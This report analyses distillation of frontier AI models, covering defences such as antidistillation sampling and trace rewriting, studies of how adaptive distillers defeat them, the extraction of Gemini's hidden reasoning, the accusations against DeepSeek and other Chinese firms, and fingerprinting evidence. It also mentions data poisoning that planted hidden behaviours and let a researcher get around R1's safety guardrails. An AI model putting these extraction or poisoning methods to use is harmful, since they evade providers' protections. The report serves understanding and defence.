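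Since April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared data about distillation attacks through the Frontier Model Forum. The data could expose a campaign that a distiller has split across the three companies. If Anthropic passes on the payment details or network addresses behind a banned account, OpenAI can search its own records for them.

CNAS gives two legal reasons why companies are cautious about sharing information with each other. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers' messages and records. The Act has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it is unsettled whether this exception covers routine sharing across an industry. CNAS wants the government to clarify both points.

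CNAS also suggests a way to compare prompts without revealing them. Each company would convert suspicious prompts into short codes called hashes and put them in a shared database. Matching codes from two companies would suggest a single campaign. Social media companies already use this method to find copies of terrorist material. But distillers can vary their prompts, and changing one word completely changes an ordinary hash. The companies would therefore need a kind of hash that gives similar codes for similar text.

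The Forum's limited membership is another weakness. Elon Musk's company xAI did not belong when CNAS published its paper in June. CNAS also recommended bringing in commercial routers such as OpenRouter. Without the routers' customer records, the developers may not learn who was using the accounts, even if they pool what they know.

### Making answers worse to train on

Some researchers have instead tried to limit how much a distiller can learn from the outputs it gets. Savani and colleagues proposed one such method, antidistillation sampling, in 2025.

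A language model often has several acceptable choices for the next token. Antidistillation sampling favours those that would most harm a model trained on them. The provider doesn't know which model the distiller will train, so it estimates the harm with a small model of its own, called a proxy student.

Let θ stand for the proxy's parameters and q_θ(t|x) for the probability it gives to token t after the text x. Let g be the gradient of the proxy's error on some chosen task, such as mathematics. Changing the parameters in the direction of g makes the proxy worse at that task. Training on token t changes the parameters by a small step, of size η, that makes t more likely. The resulting change in the proxy's error is approximately

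$$\eta\, g\cdot\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(t\mid x)$$

Calculating this separately for every token in the vocabulary would be very slow. But the product of the two gradients is also the rate at which log q_θ(t|x) changes as the parameters move along g. The provider can therefore estimate it for all tokens at once by comparing two copies of the proxy:

$$\Delta(t\mid x)=\frac{\log q_{\theta+\varepsilon g}(t\mid x)-\log q_\theta(t\mid x)}{\varepsilon}$$

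One copy is the original, and the other is slightly worse at mathematics, by an amount that depends on the small number ε. If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, a student that learns to write that token will probably get worse too. The teacher then chooses its next token with probability

$$\tilde p(t\mid x)\propto\exp\left(\frac{\log p(t\mid x)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\Delta(t\mid x)\right)$$

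Here p is the teacher's normal probability, τ is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0, the teacher behaves normally. Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher is equally likely to continue with "First" or "Perhaps". If λΔ is 0 for "First" and 1 for "Perhaps", the probability of "Perhaps" rises from 50% to 73%. Hundreds of such choices in one answer can make it poor training data for a student model.

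Savani and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Their teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and their student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With settings that kept the teacher at least 70% accurate, the method lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% when it lowered the teacher's by 20%. This hurts the distiller more than the customer, but few customers would pay for a mathematics model made 20% less accurate.

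In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid that drawback. They let the teacher solve the problem normally, then had a second language model rewrite its reasoning before the customer saw it. The rewritten reasoning had to make sense and lead to the same answer, but be less useful for training.

In the simplest version, the researchers told the second model in plain language how they wanted the reasoning rewritten. They improved on this by having another model propose new instructions based on how well earlier ones had worked. They scored each instruction by training several proxy students on the original and the rewritten reasoning and measuring the average difference in accuracy. The best instructions reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved.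 More capable students lost more accuracy, apparently because they learned the damaged reasoning more thoroughly. The researchers also used rewriting to plant watermarks, which could help a provider identify a distilled model.

The 61.3% is the largest reduction, not a typical one. Ma and colleagues also assumed that the distiller used a single teacher model and would train on whatever it received. Rewriting applies only to reasoning that a company shows users, and the leading American companies already hide most of their models' reasoning.

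According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code revealed in March 2026 that Anthropic had used two related methods in Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic added descriptions of nonexistent tools to the hidden instructions for some sessions, presumably to spoil those sessions as training data. It also summarised the reasoning that Claude wrote between tool calls.

### Tests of the defences

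*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine versions of simpler defences. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the student was an older Qwen model with 7 billion. Jiang collected the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general writing, applied one defence at a time, and trained a new student on each altered set.

Three versions paraphrased the answers, each more freely than the last. Three others replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. One removed the reasoning, and two cut answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens. Jiang tested every student model on mathematics, programming and conversation, which gave 27 results.

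Removing the reasoning was the only defence that made a large difference, and only in mathematics, where the student's score fell from 67.8% to 31.4%. In the other 26 results, the student kept at least 93% of the score it reached without a defence. Removing the reasoning did not hurt its programming, and after the heaviest paraphrasing its mathematics score rose slightly, to 69.4%. When 30% of the answers were wrong, its conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its programming score rose from 91.5% to 93.9%. Giving wrong answers to nearly a third of requests would also drive away a provider's customers long before it stopped anyone from distilling the model.

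Jiang concluded that defences applied to a model's output are generally insufficient. This conclusion calls for some caution because the student was already capable before training. Jiang compared each student with one trained on undefended answers, so a small difference could mean either that the defence failed or that the student had little to learn from the teacher. The teacher and student also came from the same model family. On the other hand, the distiller in the experiment was unusually passive, asking each question once and training on every answer without checking any. Jiang did not test antidistillation sampling.

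Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, used the same models and the same 5,231 questions as Savani and colleagues, but let the distiller react to the defence. They distinguished the distiller's data budget, the number of different questions it has, from its query budget, the number of requests it can send. Earlier tests had treated these as equal. They set no limit on work done on the distiller's own computers, because a provider cannot limit it.

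| What the distiller does | Requests | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes repeated passages from the answers | 5,231 | Higher than with no distillation, at every strength of the defence |
| Also asks again after a wrong answer | 10,462 or more | Almost as high as without the defence, at the three weakest strengths |
| Also makes every answer begin with "First" | Up to 20,924 | Almost as high as without the defence, at every strength |

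A distiller can easily delete repetitions, because the altered answers often contained obvious ones. It can also send the additional requests without much difficulty. A network of 300 accounts could send 10,462 in four days if each sent about nine a day. Honest customers also ask again when an answer is wrong. If each attempt has an even chance of being right, they need two attempts on average, and a provider that allows this cannot easily stop a distiller from doing the same. A stronger defence produces more wrong answers, which gives both customers and distillers more reason to repeat requests.

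The last step depends on prefilling, a feature that lets a customer write the start of the model's answer. Starting the answer with the word "First" raised the student's accuracy by about five percentage points, because an ordinary opening made the rest of the answer less disordered. Anthropic removed prefilling from Claude with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but DeepSeek still offers it, so the same defence could protect some companies' models but not others.

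These results come from small models and school mathematics, where the distiller has an answer key. A distiller collecting advice on law or software design would find it much harder to tell which answers to request again. Libon and her colleagues also didn't test trace rewriting, which is meant to leave no obvious errors to delete. Even so, real distillers are probably more like the ones in Libon's study than the ones in Jiang's. In their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the three US agencies also warned that Chinese companies check output quality to detect countermeasures.

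### Why a useful answer is hard to protect

A provider can weaken distillation with little harm to customers only if the student model needs something that customers don't. The provider's model's reasoning is the best candidate, because many customers only want the result. This is why Jiang's most effective defence and most of Anthropic's recent changes involve withholding that reasoning.

Removing the reasoning works less well when the answer itself shows how to do the task. Jiang's student model, for example, could still learn from correct code after the reasoning was removed. Customers who ask for a proof or a detailed explanation are paying for the reasoning, so the provider can't remove it without making the product worse.

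A model's grades of answers are even harder to protect. If a distiller asks which of two answers is better, the useful information may be a single letter. The provider could sometimes give the wrong letter, but this would also mislead honest customers, such as a bank testing its chatbot. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek used its models to grade answers and filter data. Hiding or rewriting the models' reasoning would not prevent either use, so OpenAI has to rely on recognising the customer or the pattern of requests.

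Distillers can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes as harder to detect than direct attacks. A classifier that judged the original users' requests correctly would let them through. Hiding the model's reasoning still helps, because it keeps the reasoning out of the conversations that resellers record.

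### Do distillers move to the least protected provider?

OpenAI argued in its memo that protecting one company's models is not enough, because distillers will move to whichever provider is least protected. Anthropic made a similar argument in October when it urged other developers, platforms and hosting companies to strengthen their defences. The argument suits both companies because they can use it to seek industry rules and government help with defences that each would otherwise pay for alone.

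Distillers change routes when a provider blocks them, as the NSA, CISA and FBI noted in their advisory, but the new route can lead to the same model. For example, a distiller who loses an Anthropic account can continue to distill Claude through a cloud platform with weaker protections.

There is less evidence that distillers give up a strong model for a weaker one that is easier to access. The same agencies say that Chinese companies try to take the best capabilities of each American frontier model. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during a campaign it attributed to the Chinese company MiniMax, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax apparently chose the new model for its capabilities rather than because it was poorly protected.

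Distillers can avoid developers' protections by using open-weight models, which they can run themselves without false accounts or the risk of a ban, and many developers do. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* notes that Nvidia distilled its latest Nemotron models in large part from Chinese open-weight ones. The companies that accessed Claude and GPT despite the restrictions presumably expected to gain something that they could not get from open-weight models.

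The timing of the campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September does little to support its argument. The campaign began by early July, before Anthropic's limits on editing conversations applied to new accounts, so those limits cannot have driven the operators to OpenAI.

OpenAI's argument is most convincing for models of similar ability. If GPT and Claude are about equally good at programming and only Claude's reasoning is well protected, a distiller has an obvious reason to choose GPT. If Claude is much better, the distiller may accept higher costs and more bans to keep using it. Even then, one company's defences help that company, because they make its best model more expensive to distil or force the distiller to use a weaker one.

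## Do other companies and the US government report the same thing?

Google and Anthropic also reported distillation of their models in February 2026. Google described a large campaign without naming anyone, and Anthropic named DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies. In September 2026, three US agencies accused DeepSeek and five others of distillation, and in November Reuters described papers by Chinese researchers who openly trained models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic's report is the best support for OpenAI's claim about access, but the clearest evidence of training concerns Chinese organisations other than DeepSeek.

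### Google's report on Gemini

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the day OpenAI sent its memo, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. Gemini usually shows users only a summary of its reasoning. The prompts included an instruction to keep its thinking strictly in the main language of the user's question, which Google took as an attempt to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. The questions covered many kinds of tasks in languages other than English, so Google inferred that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in those languages.

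DeepSeek had a related aim when it rewarded R1 for reasoning in one language. But anyone building a reasoning model for Korean or Arabic speakers would have a related aim too, so the resemblance is far too weak to identify a culprit.

Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. If that is right, whoever sent the prompts may have collected many ordinary answers but little of the reasoning they wanted. The campaign is therefore better evidence of an attempt than of successful distillation. Google did not say how many accounts were involved, and it offered no evidence that anyone had trained a model on the answers.

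OpenAI told Congress that distillation came mostly from China, but Google blamed researchers and private companies "all over the world". In the same report, Google described Chinese state-backed hackers using Gemini to find weaknesses in American targets. Google may have been more reluctant to accuse a company than state-backed hackers, or it may not have known who was responsible for the distillation.

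Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) was somewhat sceptical of Google's report, treating it as a self-assessment that cast Google as both victim and hero. It also called it a "somewhat loaded position" to describe such copying as intellectual property theft.

### Anthropic's three campaigns

Eleven days later, on 23 February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It gave a separate total for each company.

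| Company | Exchanges | What the requests sought | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading and politically safe answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use and computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and timing against its product plans |

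DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies, but it accounted for less than 1% of the 16 million exchanges reported in headlines, so that figure mostly reflects the other two.

The 150,000 exchanges Anthropic counted are still a lot for ordinary testing. DeepSeek's own account of testing GPT-4o on competition mathematics implies nearly 6,000 answers, and Anthropic's count is about 25 times that. A company could reach 150,000 by running many tests on many versions of Claude, but that explanation is unlikely because the requests asked Claude to invent the reasoning behind existing answers, which a test of its ability doesn't require.

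The DeepSeek accounts also asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, including ones about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects. An engineer who only wanted help with a bug would have no use for such material, but a company that offers a chatbot in China would, because Chinese rules restrict what the chatbot may say. Other Chinese developers have the same need, so the requests are stronger evidence of their purpose than of who sent them.

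Anthropic said it traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek using metadata, the information that accompanies a request, such as its time and network address. That is a firmer claim than OpenAI's "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees", since a shared payment card could explain an association but would not normally identify a specific researcher. Anthropic did not publish the metadata or explain which details identified the researchers, so outsiders have to trust its judgement.

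Anthropic also gave no dates for the DeepSeek campaign and did not name a DeepSeek model that had benefited. Its evidence of training is stronger for MiniMax, though still circumstantial. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could compare the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, made a similar distinction when he spoke to Fox News. He called the Chinese companies' gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but said that Anthropic could not measure them precisely. He was more definite about the collection of outputs, saying "they distilled us at scale." His confidence about the volume is reasonable because Anthropic counted the exchanges, while it had no comparable way to observe the gains.

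Like OpenAI, Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and wants certain policies from the US government. It supports export controls on advanced chips, and it argued in the same report that people wrongly took Chinese progress as proof that the controls had failed. It later wrote to lawmakers about Alibaba too, and Lawfare quotes its suggestion that the United States "penalize bad behavior" by Chinese AI companies. These interests are a reason to question how Anthropic interpreted the traffic, but a poor reason to think it invented 150,000 exchanges.

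### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA (the foreign intelligence agency) and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

The agencies went further on training than OpenAI had in the published passages of its memo. They said DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to produce synthetic training data for its models, "including R1". They also listed 12 American models that they said DeepSeek had distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3.

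Most of those 12 did not exist when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The table sorts them by release date. OpenAI has no products called exactly "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano", so their places in the table are guesses.

| Released | Models the agencies listed for DeepSeek |
|---|---|
| Before V3 and R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" |
| February to July 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, Grok 4, probably "GPT-4 Nano" |
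| August and September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

DeepSeek could not have trained the original R1 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out eight months later. The agencies may have used "R1" and "V3" to mean whole families of models, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025 and released V3.2 that December. That would explain most of the list, but not the agencies' mid-2025 dates, because Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Most likely, the agencies combined evidence from different periods and described it carelessly.

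For the original R1, the only models left on the list are GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly a smaller related model. The theory that DeepSeek copied R1's reasoning from OpenAI depends mainly on o1, which is not on the list, so the published list doesn't support it. The agencies may have left o1 out by mistake or because their information was incomplete.

The skills the agencies listed are also a poor match for R1's reputation. They include legal work, creative and occupational writing, question answering, coaching and acting as an agent, but not competition mathematics or programming, where R1 impressed people most. The agencies did list mathematics and software engineering for Moonshot, so they were not simply avoiding technical subjects.

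Their entry for Moonshot has a different oddity. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could have distilled without a false account.

The agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' AI development. They inferred this from the campaigns' "sheer scale" and sophistication. But a company can collect a great deal of data that contributes only modestly to its models. To show that distillation was the core, the agencies would have needed to compare it with the companies' other work, such as pre-training and reinforcement learning, and they published no such comparison.

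They also wrote that the Chinese AI sector as a whole had turned to a "comprehensive distillation strategy". ByteDance, one of China's largest AI developers, may be an exception. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) relays a newsletter's report that the company's founder banned the practice in 2023, before American retaliation was much of a threat. Employees may not all have obeyed the ban, but Anthropic has not accused ByteDance, and the agencies did not name it.

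The agencies' phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" is weaker than it may first appear. As The Next Web noted, knowing about distillation is different from directing it, and the agencies called even the awareness only "likely". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) pointed out that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. The Chinese government could easily have known by September 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been making their accusations in public for months. The phrase doesn't establish whether officials knew in late 2024, which is a more interesting question.

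The agencies' advisory described the distillation methods in some detail. According to SecureWorld, the agencies reported between thousands and millions of queries on a single topic and classified the techniques under MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Security staff can use these details to look for similar activity, but not to check the accusation against DeepSeek. When discussing DeepSeek, the agencies did not give the number of accounts or exchanges, quote any prompts or explain how they had traced the requests.

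The only footnote in that account cites DeepSeek's technical report on V3 as the source of the $5.6 million training cost. The agencies called that figure misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data, but they did not estimate that cost.

Intelligence agencies often withhold evidence to protect their sources, and the NSA may know much more than it published. Still, readers can trust the advisory only as much as they trust the agencies' judgement, and the mistakes about dates are a reason to be cautious about the claims on R1 in particular.

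### How independent are the accounts?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each run their own models and keep their own logs, so a mistake in OpenAI's records could not have produced the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's. OpenAI and Anthropic separately reported disguised traffic that they connect to DeepSeek, which makes the case that DeepSeek accessed their models considerably stronger.

OpenAI and Anthropic have separate logs, but they may not have identified DeepSeek entirely independently. Anthropic said that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, and that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies. If OpenAI had told Anthropic that a payment card belonged to a DeepSeek employee, and Anthropic then found the card on 50 Claude accounts, the Claude traffic would be new evidence, but the link to DeepSeek would depend on OpenAI having been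 right about the card. Anthropic did not say whether partners had helped it identify DeepSeek or only the other two companies. It did say it had traced specific researchers, which suggests that it had at least some evidence of its own.

Google's report confirms that a third company saw people trying to extract hidden reasoning in bulk, which makes the other two accounts more plausible, but it adds nothing about DeepSeek.

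The government's evidence is harder to separate from the companies'. Anthropic said in February that it was passing indicators to "relevant authorities". In April Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*), which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of 24,000. The September advisory repeats several of Anthropic's findings, including MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and the prompts that asked a model to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer. SecureWorld notes that the agencies cited industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts.

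Some of the advisory cannot have come from Anthropic's February report. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled Gemini and Grok, which neither Google nor Anthropic had said in February. They also described StepFun employees sharing pools of accounts, and central systems that chose the cheapest route for each request and removed identifying details from it. A model's developer would struggle to detect such systems in its own logs, because they run on the distiller's side. The agencies may have learned about them from intelligence, intermediaries, or an informant in one of the companies. They do not give their sources, so it would be wrong either to dismiss the advisory as a summary of company complaints or to treat it as fully independent evidence.

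The agencies were also supporting a policy the White House had already announced. SecureWorld describes the advisory as part of a wider administration effort against adversarial distillation. The advisory could still be accurate, but the agencies were not neutral investigators of OpenAI's complaint.

### What Chinese papers disclose

American companies can see the requests sent to their models, but they can't see whether the responses are used to train another model. The people who train that other model can see both, and some of them publish what they did.

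Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Their findings appeared on 17 November in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story. They concluded that distillation from American models had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. The 300 documents are the material they searched, not 300 proven cases, but three of the papers they described show training directly:

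- In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers with GPT-4o mini, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
- In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them.
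- In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported that GPT-4o had written plans for coordinating several AI agents on a programming problem. They used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

These papers don't rely on the American companies' logs, and the researchers who wrote them had no obvious reason to falsely report using an American model as a teacher. The Alibaba paper matters most for the wider dispute, because Alibaba is a commercial developer and one of the six companies in the advisory. In it, Alibaba's own staff name GPT-4o as a source of training data, which is better evidence of training on an American model's output than anything OpenAI, Anthropic or the agencies published about DeepSeek.

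None of the three papers comes from DeepSeek, but the Shanghai paper bears on the dispute over R1. DeepSeek had said that o1's API was hard to reach from mainland China, yet the paper shows that a Chinese university group obtained thousands of o1 answers within about two months of the model's first release. 5,000 answers is about the number that could have replaced R1-Zero's solutions in the small fine-tuning set DeepSeek made for R1. The paper shows that DeepSeek had the opportunity to obtain o1 answers, but not that it did so.

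A review of published documents also misses undisclosed distillation. A company that uses false accounts is unlikely to describe them in a paper or patent, so the lack of a similar DeepSeek paper is weak evidence in its favour.

Reuters had done a smaller review of more than 80 papers and patents in the summer. It found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Reuters built on work by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. The two reviews are very strong evidence that Chinese organisations train on outputs from American models.

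The people Reuters interviewed for its November story disagreed about how much distillation matters. A former Alibaba engineer, speaking anonymously, said it appeals to developers short of computing power because a Chinese team can get an American model's answer to a difficult question once and reuse it in training. A US official said Washington believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

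Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, chiefly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction to distil American models. This open support for the technique does not show that officials knew about false accounts at DeepSeek.

### China's replies

China's Commerce Ministry first answered the accusations directly in July 2026, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. CSET, a Georgetown centre, observed in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. Both claims could be true, since companies can distil their own models, but the Alibaba paper makes the flat denial untenable.

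The ministry relied more on the second argument after the September advisory. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), it called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique, accused the United States of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry also rejected the advisory. Whether distillation is normal has little bearing on whether DeepSeek researchers used disguised accounts. DeepSeek and the other five companies did not respond to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web.

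Chinese officials were somewhat more accommodating in private. Reuters' sources said US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it when it amounted to intellectual property theft. A US official familiar with the exchange said the regulators made no concrete commitments.

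## Can a model's own behaviour show that it was distilled?

Outsiders cannot check the logs and intelligence behind the accusations, but they can download V3 and R1, question them as often as they like, and read the probability the models give to every token. A student model tends to pick up its teacher's habits along with its abilities, so several groups have searched DeepSeek's models for traces of OpenAI's models.

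### A model that calls itself ChatGPT

Within days of V3's release in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT* (2024) reported the same from the outlet's own tests, in which V3 claimed to be a version of GPT-4 from 2023. The AI researcher Lucas Beyer tried it eight times, and it identified itself as ChatGPT in five of them, according to Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem*. With so few tries, the true rate of such answers could be from about 30% to 85%.

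Mahmood told the Select Committee that V3 did this because DeepSeek had distilled so much. But a model can pick up a noticeable habit from very little text. In the same testimony, Mahmood described an October 2025 experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model with 13 billion parameters, and larger models did not need more. Ordinary ChatGPT answers probably have less effect than documents written to plant a behaviour, but V3's mistake is still a poor measure of how much OpenAI text V3 was trained on.

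Other models also misidentify themselves. Neowin noted that Google's Gemini-Pro had identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin when users asked in Chinese, and few people would conclude that Google built Gemini by copying Baidu.

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the confusion more systematically. The researchers started with 50 prompts about topics such as a model's maker, location and technology, then used a program to rewrite them repeatedly to find versions that produced contradictory answers. V3 claimed another known identity in 25% of attempts and R1 in 29%. Alibaba's Qwen-Max also did so in 25%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao almost never did. When the researchers excluded prompts that themselves contained identity keywords, V3's figure fell to 7% and R1's to 5%.

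Lee and colleagues treated a high score as a sign of distillation, but their results for base models suggest that a model can also score high because it has not been taught its own identity. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 28.8% before its assistant training, higher than V3, and 8.2% afterwards. Alibaba's largest open Qwen 2.5 model went from 21.1% to zero. Assistant training does not undo what a model has already learned from OpenAI's text, so the scores probably fell because the developers taught the models who they were, which DeepSeek may have done less thoroughly.

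DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash apparently still calls itself ChatGPT. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that it did so in 64% of fresh conversations. Yet a classifier could recognise 98% of its replies as not coming from GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, so a model can call itself ChatGPT without writing like OpenAI's current products. Tian considers such self-reports useless for identifying a model, partly because a hidden instruction can make a model give almost any name.

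### Writing like an OpenAI model

In 2025 Copyleaks, a company that sells AI-detection software, published a study of R1's writing style. According to Windows Central's *Is DeepSeek AI a brand new secondhand ChatGPT*, the company had used its method to recognise text from OpenAI's models, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Copyleaks attributed a text to a model only if all three of its classifiers agreed. It reported a 74.2% stylistic overlap between R1 and OpenAI's model, and Fudzilla gave the method's false-positive rate as 0.04%.

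That rate measures how often the classifiers credit a text to the wrong model, so it does not make it almost certain that R1 was distilled. R1 wrote all the texts in question, so every attribution to OpenAI was in that sense an error. Judging whether R1 was distilled would require knowing how often an independently trained model resembles OpenAI's this closely, and the published figures do not include that.

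Copyleaks found that 99.3% of texts from Microsoft's Phi-4, the study's comparison model, matched no known model, and took this as confirmation that Microsoft had developed Phi-4 independently. But Microsoft named GPT-4 as Phi-4's teacher in its technical report. The method therefore seems to have missed that Phi-4 was trained on OpenAI's outputs.

Lee and colleagues came to a different view of Phi-4 when they compared various models' answers with GPT-4o's. They had a language model rate the similarity in style, logic and content from 1 to 5, and measured how many word pairs the answers shared.

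| Model | Rated similarity to GPT-4o (August 2024) | Word-pair overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 4.24 | 0.269 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 | 0.252 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 | 0.220 |
| Phi-4 | 4.05 | 0.277 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.90 | 0.244 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 | 0.189 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 | 0.213 |

V3's rating is high, but Qwen-Max's is higher and Phi-4's is nearly the same. V3 also overlaps less with GPT-4o in word pairs than the model from the French company Mistral does. The researchers showed that training a small model on GPT-4o's answers raises its rating. A high rating is therefore consistent with distillation, but it could have other causes.

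The most informative study of style is Mansour and Heckel's *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024). They gave seven models the same prompts from OpenHermes-2.5, a public collection of training examples, and trained a small classifier on 10,000 answers from each to tell the models apart in pairs. It did fairly well on every pair except V3 and GPT-4o, where it was wrong 48.7% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. A much stronger classifier was still wrong 30% of the time on this pair. V3 and GPT-4o were significantly easier to tell apart on prompts from two other public collections, Alpaca and UltraChat.

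As a control, Mansour and Heckel trained a small Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 OpenHermes prompts and tested it on others. The stronger classifier's error rate in telling the Qwen model apart from GPT-4o rose from 2.6% before this training to 20.2% after it, compared with 30% for V3. They suggested that DeepSeek's fine-tuning data had included GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes prompts.

Some developers likewise thought the May 2025 update to R1 resembled Google's Gemini. Such a resemblance is only a reason to investigate until someone measures how often unrelated models are just as similar.

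### AI-written text on the web

V3 could also resemble OpenAI's models because it was trained on web pages, which DeepSeek says contained many of those models' answers, or on the public datasets of ChatGPT text that TechCrunch pointed to. A developer can therefore train on a lot of OpenAI's output without sending OpenAI any requests.

Mahmood's testimony gives an example of how easily web text gets into a model. A Western researcher altered text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek later scraped that text and trained R1 on it, presumably without knowing about the changes. The researcher could then use what he had planted to get around R1's safety guardrails.

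Web text explains the self-identification well. A model trained on pages where a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT learns that chatbots answer this way, and Llama's base model scored high, as one would expect if such pages were common. Web text can also explain part of the general resemblance that Copyleaks and Lee found, since R1 could have inherited web phrasing from V3.

Training on web text is less convincing as a full explanation of Lee's ratings, because American developers train on the web too, and Claude and Llama resemble GPT-4o much less than V3 does. Developers filter web text differently, but they also choose different fine-tuning examples, which strongly influence style.

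Mansour and Heckel's result is the hardest to explain this way. If V3's resemblance to GPT-4o came from web pages, the resemblance should have been about as strong on Alpaca and UltraChat prompts as on OpenHermes ones. The timing also fits poorly. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and DeepSeek gives July 2024 as V3 Base's knowledge cutoff, which left about two months for GPT-4o's answers to spread. Older OpenAI models may have written in much the same style, though.

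DeepSeek could still have got such data without querying GPT-4o. OpenHermes comes with AI-written answers, so DeepSeek may have trained on a public copy. It may also have bought a dataset from a supplier that had used GPT-4o. The result is reasonable evidence that V3 trained on OpenAI-style answers to these prompts, but not evidence that DeepSeek's staff collected them.

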